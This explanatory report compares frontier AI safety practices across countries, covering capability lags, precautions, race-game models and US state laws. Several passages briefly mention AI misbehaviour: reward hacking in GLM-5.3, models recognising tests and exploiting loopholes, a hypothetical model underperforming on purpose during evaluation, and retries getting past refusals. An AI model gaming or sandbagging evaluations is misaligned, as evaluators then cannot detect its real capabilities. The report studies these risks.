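# Do national AI safety practices differ in rigour, and does regulation make frontier development safer?

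## What is compared, and what rigour means

Frontier AI safety practices are the measures that developers of the most capable AI models use to try to keep those models from causing serious harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time, and a frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains such models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document setting out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most safety practices are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal duties. That raises the questions of whether developers are more careful in some countries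 than in others and whether the law explains any difference.

### Who builds frontier models, and how far apart they are

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (based in Britain), Meta and xAI. The Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, ByteDance and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Europe has Mistral, in France, but its place at the frontier is doubtful. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many test results into one score. Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 in May 2025, while DeepSeek's R1, from January of that year, scored 139 and OpenAI's o3, from April, scored 147. Europe matters to this comparison mostly for the laws it makes.

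Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones by taking the best Chinese score on each day and counting back to the last day on which the leading American model scored the same or lower. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. The 14-month gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old.

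For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Almost all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison is a reasonable proxy for the national one. The exceptions include Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is available only through an online service, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are published. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged behind the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 index points.

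Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI's own trend line shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gap equals almost seven months, not four. A likely reason is that closed models recently made some large jumps, which widen the gap in points immediately but the gap in months only as time passes. Four months is therefore probably a low estimate. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the study as partly advocacy.

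The most careful measurements concern cyberattacks, because governments run them. Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), are government-backed bodies that test frontier models, usually without any power to punish. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack unaided, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's Barry puts the successor model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

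AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was close to Anthropic's newest models on coding. CAISI was evaluating a rival country's model, so its finding deserves some suspicion, but the British result falls in the same range. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

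Other measures of the US lead over China give different results. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3 per cent in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. He was comparing scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, and a percentage difference in scores does not correspond to a fixed number of months. By late November, Ahmed (2026) described a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, attributing it partly to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The best-supported estimate for mid-2026 is a lag of four to seven months, and it is unclear whether the gap has widened or narrowed since.

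None of these figures measures precautions. They also compare models by release date, so a model that a developer is already using in-house does not count until it is released. AISI adds that its results cover only cyber skills and cannot be generalised to other skills, and that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them. The figures also do not capture the wider contest that people often mean by "the gap". Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that people routinely mistake resources such as talent, electricity and data for capability. China, for instance, generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips needed to use that power for computing.

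The lag affects how to compare precautions. A developer whose model cannot yet break into a network has less to guard against than one whose model can. Comparing Z.ai's precautions of June 2026 with Anthropic's of the same month therefore makes Z.ai look good or bad for the wrong reasons. It is fairer to compare them with the precautions Anthropic took some months earlier, when its models had reached the same level.

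### Precautions over the life of a model

A developer takes a precaution when it gives up time, money or capability to lower the risk of serious harm. Precautions start in training, when the developer chooses what the model learns from and can leave out, say, laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. The developer can also correct bad behaviour that training produces. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai studied and tried to prevent "reward hacking" in GLM-5.3, in which the model found loopholes that earned it rewards without solving the problem.

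The finished model is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Security therefore means restricting access to a few people, hardening servers and setting alarms for large transfers. The developer's staff may use the model for coding and experiments well before the public sees it. The precautions at this stage are narrow permissions, logs of what the model does and human approval for risky steps. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover security or internal use before then.

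Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. In one AISI test, the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Safety frameworks tie such tests to a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for further safeguards from the developer. The tests have become less reliable, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability.

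Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests or doing things it isn't permitted to do. Some change the model itself, such as refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as classifiers that screen questions and answers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards before release because their tests could not rule out that the new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

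Releasing a model in stages or withholding part of it is also a precaution. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. After release, the developer can monitor use, ban abusive customers, repair broken safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, and it gives other developers a chance to avoid the same failure.

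Publishing a model's weights cuts this sequence short. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on control over access, as AISI points out, and the developer gives up that control with the first download. Users can often train refusals away. The developer can't withdraw the model, because copies remain on private machines, and securing the weights no longer serves a purpose. Only the precautions taken before publication remain, and safety depends more on them because nobody can correct a mistake later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That left at most eleven days after release in which a bad test result could still have changed the plan.

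Open weights also have benefits. They let hospitals or companies run a model without sending data to anyone, and some safety research needs them, including part of AISI's own. The hardware needed to run the largest models also limits who can misuse them. Mozilla's set-up for running Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware, though other software requires as few as eight very powerful ones. The harder problem for comparing countries is that leading Chinese developers publish their weights and leading American developers mostly do not, so an apparent national difference may come from the choice between open and closed release. For example, gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model, loses the same later precautions as any open-weight Chinese model.

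### Four tests of rigour

Developers and governments both like to call their precautions rigorous. The word is useful only if it has parts that someone can check, and four cover most of what matters:

- coverage: how far the precaution reaches the serious risks, at the stages where they arise;
- binding force: whether the developer can drop it at will;
- outside checking: whether anyone other than the developer can see if it happened and worked;
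- consequences: what follows if the developer fails to do it, or does it badly.

Suppose an invented developer, Larch, promises on its website to test, before releasing a model, whether it can break into a company network unaided, and not to release it if it can.

The promise has narrow coverage. It leaves out biological weapons and models that evade their operators' control, and it applies only from release, so Larch's engineers could use a dangerous model internally for months before then. The promise also has almost no binding force, because Larch can edit the page at any time, even on launch day. A law that obliged Larch to follow its own published framework would make the promise binding, but only until Larch rewrote it.

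Outside checking matters because whoever designs a test has a large influence on its result. AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) on each attempt at a simulated network, and models get further when they use more. Larch could set the limit at one million, see the model fail the task, and truthfully announce that it had passed the safety test. Cost would not justify the lower limit, since a full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85 at list prices. An outside tester with proper access would notice the low limit. If Larch releases the model anyway, it may lose a few customers and some goodwill. It would have more to lose if a regulator had the power to fine it or halt the release, and used that power.

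Adding the four into one score would be a mistake. A duty to label AI-generated pictures can be binding, audited and backed by heavy fines, but it does nothing about pathogens because it doesn't cover them. Binding force and outside checking can partly replace each other. A voluntary promise that an independent tester checks in public may constrain a company more than a statute nobody enforces. A rigorous precaution can also fail. If Larch's model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose, the result will be wrong even with a binding rule, an honest auditor and a large fine.

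### Rule, practice and behaviour

Evidence about national differences may concern written rules, developers' practices or models' behaviour, and people often confuse the three. A statute that requires cyber tests is a rule. The tests that Larch's engineers actually run, and their budget for them, are practice. Whether the finished model helps a stranger break into a network is behaviour.

Each can be strong where the others are weak. Larch's country may have a strict statute that Larch satisfies with a weak test. A developer with no legal duty at all may test thoroughly for fear of lawsuits. Behaviour is the hardest to trace to its cause, since a model may be harmless because its developer took care or merely because it is not very capable. Refusals can mislead as well. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how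 a program functions from its finished code), but a few repeat attempts got past these refusals. Someone who tried each task only once would have recorded a safeguard that was almost absent.

The levels also matter for the question about regulation. To show that a law made development safer, one has to show that developers changed their practice because of it and that the change lowered the risk. Z.ai's delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights is evidence about its practice, but it doesn't show whether any rule prompted the delay. Experts who grade companies face the same difficulty, since a company's published framework is far easier to examine than its internal routine.

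### What "safety" refers to

"Safety" covers at least three aims. The first is content control, or keeping a model from producing speech that a government or company does not want. The second is product safety, or protecting users and bystanders from ordinary harms such as fraud, bad medical advice or a chatbot that encourages dependence. The third is preventing catastrophic harm, including from mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

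Chinese regulation has shifted among these aims over time. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting the state's existing controls on information. Later rules deal with the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Sheehan calls the result the most extensive and detailed AI regulation in the world. He also writes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States, where it has deep roots.

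Both statements can be true, but they produce opposite rankings. China is ahead if the measure is binding rules on AI of any kind. The United States is ahead if the measure is how long a country has worked on tests for models that can devise new pathogens or evade their operators. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* made a similar choice when it narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of capability and left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. For frontier development, preventing catastrophe matters most, and a country's record on the other two aims is weak evidence of its record on this one.

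Weak evidence still has some value here, because regulators can reuse a system built for another purpose. Sheehan describes a Chinese system of compulsory registration and model testing that regulators first used to control information and then turned to other purposes. A regulator that can already make a company submit a model for testing on forbidden speech could use the same power to demand the model and check whether it helps people make a nerve agent, though it would need new tests and people who understand them.

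## Race models of why developers skip precautions

People often argue that a developer has to cut corners because its rivals will. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that argument holds. The models below can help identify which conditions would make a race dangerous and when a rule in one country would help. They contain no data on actual companies, so they can't show that any of them are racing.

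### A game with two developers

In this example with invented numbers, Larch now has one rival, Alder, in another country. Both want to be first with a new model, and being first is worth 10. Each decides once whether to take precautions, without seeing the other's decision. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one skips precautions, the time it saves lets it win 80% of the time. A winner that took precautions never causes a disaster, but one that skipped them has a 10% chance of causing one, in which case each developer loses D.

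Suppose Alder is careful. If Larch is careful too, it can expect 5. If Larch skips precautions, it wins 80% of the time, which is worth 8 on average, but causes a disaster 8% of the time. It can then expect 8 − 0.08D, where D is its loss from a disaster. Larch does better by skipping precautions if the extra 3 exceeds 0.08D, which is true when D is below 37.5.

If Alder skips precautions, a careful Larch wins only 20% of the time and still suffers from Alder's disasters, so it can expect 2 − 0.08D. If Larch skips them too, it can expect 5 − 0.1D. Skipping again gains Larch 3, but this time it adds only two percentage points to the risk of disaster, so Larch does better by skipping as long as D is below 150.

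Below 37.5, then, skipping is dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the rival does. With D at 20 the payoffs are as follows, Larch's first:

| | Alder careful | Alder skips |
|---|---|---|
| Larch careful | 5, 5 | 0.4, 6.4 |
| Larch skips | 6.4, 0.4 | 3, 3 |

Both developers skip precautions and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When D is between 37.5 and 150, each developer does best by copying the other. Both being careful and both being careless are then Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who catch the stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. When D is above 150, each developer does best by being careful, whatever the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests for language models, classes capability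 races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In the worked game, the same two developers can face either, depending on D.

D is the developer's own loss, which may be far less than the full damage. Bankruptcy limits how much a company can lose, so it may lose little more from a disaster that kills a million people than from one that kills a thousand. The gap between D and the full damage is the basic reason to expect developers to take too few precautions.

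The same three ranges appear in the longer game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where a careless developer risks losing its own winnings. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. If one is always unsafe and the other always safe, the unsafe player can expect 121.6 if it avoids disaster, and the safe player gets 5.4. When an always-unsafe player's risk of disaster is below 51.5%, the only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe. When the risk is above 92.1%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Between those values, either outcome is stable.

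Some models give countries no reason for caution. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Disaster doesn't appear in that formula, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include a disaster, but finds that players race however large it is. The worked game gives the same result if the chance of disaster is 10% regardless of who wins or how careful they were. Larch's incentive for restraint is D multiplied by the difference its own care makes to the risk. In this case that difference is zero, so no D is large enough to restrain it. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

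### A fine on one developer or on both

With D still at 20, both developers skip precautions. Larch's government then introduces a fine for skipping, with an expected cost of 3 (for example, a fine of 30 imposed on one offender in ten). Skipping now brings Larch 3.4 if Alder is careful and 0 if Alder skips too, while being careful brings 5 and 0.4. Larch therefore becomes careful whatever Alder does.

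Alder has no such law and still prefers an expected payoff of 6.4 to one of 5, so it skips precautions. It now wins 80% of the time, and 10% of those wins end in disaster. The risk of disaster falls from 10% to 8%, while Larch's expected payoff drops from 3 to 0.4 and Alder's more than doubles. The usual argument against regulating only one side of a race is that the regulated country gives up most of its chance of winning and gains little safety.

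If both developers face the same fine and it is large enough, both are careful, the risk is zero, and each has an expected payoff of 5. Neither pays the fine. A developer could therefore lobby for a law that binds everyone and against one that binds only itself without contradicting itself. An expected fine below 1.4 changes nothing. Between 1.4 and 2.6, mutual care becomes stable but mutual carelessness remains stable too, so both could stay careless.

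One-sided regulation does much better when D is 60. Each developer then gets 5 if both are careful and −1 if both are careless, and both outcomes are stable. Suppose the developers are stuck in the careless outcome and Larch's government imposes its fine of 3. Larch becomes careful, and Alder follows because it now gets 5 by taking precautions and only 3.2 by skipping them. The risk falls to zero even though only one country has a law. Alder must believe that Larch is being careful, though, so it matters whether outsiders can check.

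A law in one country can therefore be nearly useless or completely effective, depending only on how much harm the developers think they would suffer in a disaster. A law that covers every developer selling in a large market, wherever it is based, comes closer to a fine on both developers.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets a developer choose any level of safety, whereas the worked game only lets it be careful or careless. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If it ends in disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care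 who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means teams differ a lot in ability, so a team gains comparatively little by skimping on safety. The risk falls as μ rises, and near μ = 0 the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the risk of disaster also rises by the same small amount in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity lowers this value.

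If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk.

With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

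| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity always raises the risk. More teams also raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and therefore reckless one wins. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether private or full information is riskier depends on μ and e, and full information can be safer when both are low.

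These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the race has a finish line, the best score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that giving everyone a payoff of zero after a disaster means the disaster hits all firms equally. Later models drop these assumptions one at a time and often reach different conclusions.

### What rivals know about each other

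*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best score always wins. It adds a parameter m, "decisiveness", for how reliably a better performance wins. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and 99% if m is 50. As m goes to infinity, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

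More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gives a bigger advantage. In the worked game, for example, if skipping alone gave Larch a 60% chance of winning instead of 80%, the thresholds for D would drop from 37.5 and 150 to about 17 and 25. Mutual care would then be stable at a D of 20.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut corners to win if they are close. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. They apply the model to the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proof, and the United States built up fast because it believed it was behind. The Americans also sped up after Sputnik, which publicly demonstrated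 the capability of a close rival. These examples illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues selected them and nobody can measure m for a missile race.

Another of their results is that everyone invests less in safety if the loser's work can also cause a disaster, because each developer's care protects against only part of the danger. This probably fits frontier AI better than the winner-takes-all version, because frontier developers all train and test powerful models, whoever is ahead.

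Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, by analogy with evidence that democracies try harder to limit casualties in war. A democracy racing an autocracy then chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. Of the race models, this one comes closest to predicting national differences, but the prediction follows from the assumption. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although most frontier developers are private companies.

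Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a more favourable conclusion about information because they model a different kind. In their model, each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and the risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Each firm needs to know whether its rival has stopped, and the rival's strength matters less.

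If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. A firm will continue if another month of development would raise its profits by 3%, assuming its rival stands still, and carries a 1% chance of disaster. Once the risk of continuing is as large as the gain, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so no equilibrium goes past that point. The race still goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology, and usually further, because each firm's expected gain includes profits that it would only take from the other.

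If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by stopping alone. Faster detection eventually solves this problem, but small improvements can make it worse. Each firm would like to stop second, and faster news reduces what it loses by waiting for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other's rationality only moderately, a little more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that further transparency would make possible again. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

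The models differ on the effects of information partly because they cover different kinds of it. A developer may skip precautions if it learns that a rival is close behind, but learning that the rival has stopped or is taking precautions lets it do the same without falling behind. A disclosure rule could require either kind of information or both. On this reasoning, publishing safety tests and security measures is more likely to help than publishing capability scores, though test results often reveal capabilities as well.

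### Whether a lead buys caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team takes more care when its lead is larger. If all teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. Doubling the lead therefore doubles safety, up to the maximum. People who favour keeping a large national lead sometimes argue that it would allow for precautions in this way.

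Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* how a lead can also increase the danger. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology and decide each period whether to use it or wait. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is risky, or a weaker version that it understands better. Once a state reaches the top level of knowledge, it can use the technology without risk. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for each state if there is a disaster, where e is less than 1.

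A state that has fallen behind has only crude versions of the technology. If losing would be bad enough and the crude version has a decent chance of winning, the state gambles on it. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely and would be more cautious. The risk of disaster can therefore be higher when one state is behind than when the two are level. When enmity is lower, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits and the gap is safer. The paper compares this to a race in which runners who are hopelessly behind give up and those level with the leader can win honestly, but a runner in between may see a shortcut as the only chance.

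The models disagree because they give the laggard different chances of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the best score always wins, so the leader can choose exactly the safety level that makes a challenge pointless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard has a chance in every period, and the leader may even rush to win before a reckless rival causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which gave the thresholds of 51.5% and 92.1%, somewhat supports the second model, because players turned to unsafe choices when they fell behind. However, players in an experiment have much less at stake than a government or a company, and the results seem to depend on who plays. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models playing a race game of this type adopted more extreme policies than people do.

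The best estimate for mid-2026 put Chinese developers four to seven months behind American ones. None of these race models measures the gap in months, so it isn't clear whether Chinese developers are too far behind to compete, nearly level, or in the dangerous position in between. Their AI systems are good enough to be useful, which suggests that they can still compete.

A leader might also share what it knows in exchange for a rival's caution. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and receives the leader's other discoveries in return. They compare this to the nuclear order that the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact holds only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate.

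### How regulation can backfire

In the worked game, a fine on one developer may achieve little, but it never raises the risk, because the game has only one level of carelessness. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, lets a rival be as reckless as it needs to be. The paper doesn't discuss regulation, but the effect of regulation can be worked out from its formulas.

Suppose enmity is 1 and Larch's capability exceeds Alder's by 0.7. Without a law, Larch chooses a safety level of 0.7 and wins, with a 30% chance of disaster. If a law forces Larch to adopt full safety, Alder can overtake it by cutting safety to just under 0.3, and does so because losing is as bad for Alder as a disaster. The risk rises from 30% to about 70%. If Larch's lead were only 0.2, the same law would cut the risk from 80% to about 20%, because Alder could overtake while remaining fairly safe. The law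 raises the risk when the regulated leader was already fairly careful and the unregulated rival is far behind. Enmity also has to be high. At an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.7, Alder would accept defeat rather than risk disaster, and Larch would choose full safety even without a law.

This is the strongest formal argument in these models against regulating only the leading country, but it depends on the rival being able to keep gaining speed, almost without limit, by taking more risk. In practice, skipping all its safety tests may save a developer a few weeks, but it still can't train a model without the necessary chips.

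*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds a different way that regulation can backfire, even when everyone is under the same rule. It models developers who imitate whoever is doing well, rather than calculating an equilibrium, and examines which behaviour spreads. A careless developer moves s times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability p.

When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, the results fall into three zones. Careless developers move s times as fast as careful ones but lose the prize with probability p. Universal care is better for the group than universal carelessness if p is above 1 − 1/s, but carelessness spreads if p is below 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, carelessness spreads and is better for the group. Between the thresholds, carelessness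 spreads although care would be better, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, developers are careful anyway and regulation has no effect. With more than two teams, the middle zone grows because it is more likely that at least one team is careless and wins.

When the probability that skipping precautions causes a disaster is below 0.33, more developers skip them and are better off for it, so a rule that slows everyone down makes them worse off. In long races, Han and colleagues also find conditions under which developers are more careful than they should be and less monitoring would be better.

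The last two results depend on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the payoffs of the developers. In their main model the setback hits only the careless developer, and in the extensions they spread it over the other racers, but no version includes losses to the public. That may be reasonable for a failed product launch, but a pandemic or a large cyberattack would mostly hurt people outside the race. Counting those losses makes care worthwhile at a much lower p and shrinks the zone in which regulation does harm.

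Safety research can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues find that making the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have held back. In one of their examples, where enmity between the states is low, both always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and hold back if the risk is above about 20%. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, while cutting it to 1% would lower it. A rule requiring modest safeguards might also raise the overall risk if developers treat it as permission to release.

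Applied to countries, the case against one-sided rules is that a country in a race should not constrain its own developers and should try to slow down its rivals'. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises this view and identifies four assumptions behind it, one of which is that another country is racing or probably will. In the worked game, that assumption isn't enough. When D is 60, Larch should skip precautions only if it thinks Alder is more likely than not to skip them. A government that expects its rival to race may cause it to do so by racing itself.

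### Cooperation and the market for careful products

The analysis so far assumes that precautions earn the developer no extra revenue, but customers may prefer products that work safely and pay more for them. With D at 20, mutual care becomes stable if a careful winner's model is worth 2.8 more than a careless winner's, and care becomes dominant if it is worth 13 more. The smager figure is a premium of 28%, which isn't absurd for a product that companies trust with their code and their customers' data.

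Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, respond to this objection in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They accept that in a well-functioning market, lost sales, damage to reputation and lawsuits push companies towards safe products. But they argue that this only works if customers can tell which products are safe. Buyers can't inspect a large neural network, whose decisions even specialists struggle to explain. Customers also don't bear the harm that products do to other people. If a car's brakes fail, the victims can include pedestrians who had no say in the purchase.

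The reply is strongest for precautions against helping people build weapons, which matter most here. Someone who would never ask for help with a pathogen gains nothing from a model that refuses to give it. A business does benefit from precautions that keep an AI agent within its permissions, because it doesn't want the agent deleting its files. The market therefore probably gives developers some reason to protect against loss of control, but very little reason to protect against weapons.

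Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, most of which correspond to a number in the worked game. Cooperation is easier when developers gain a lot if they are all careful, lose a lot if they are all careless, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by skipping precautions alone. The fifth condition is trust, which is decisive in the stag hunt but doesn't help when skipping precautions is the dominant strategy. To improve these conditions, Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development, sharing research problems, opening up development to oversight and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards.

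They also concede that the first company in a market doesn't always win, because later ones can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to hurry and the problem is smaller. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Where being first is an advantage, they doubt that customers, liability law and regulation together give companies enough reason to be careful, so they want the companies to cooperate.

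## Legal duties in the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan

In the race models, a law works best when it binds every competitor. The main American and European laws on frontier AI come fairly close to that, because they cover developers that offer their models in the jurisdiction, wherever those developers are based. Their requirements are weaker, because most concern documents that a developer writes about its own precautions, and hardly any of the laws specify what those precautions must be.

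### Federal requests and state laws

The American federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cyberattacks. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified set of tests and a framework for working with developers. The tests let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask for that decision while a model is still in development, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access.

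The government's access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A developer can decline the whole arrangement, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. It also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The order's coverage is narrow, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

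CAISI had already signed voluntary early-access agreements with several leading companies on 5 May, according to EY's *Executive action alert*. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor would be a meaningful addition to the June order, but the accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

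The binding duties come from three US states. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented the new law as a model for other states while the country lacked a federal framework.

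New York's final RAISE Act is much milder than the original bill. That bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's wording and does not bar releases. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

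Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It shares most of its text with California's law but adds a compulsory yearly audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common state-level model is emerging from the three laws.

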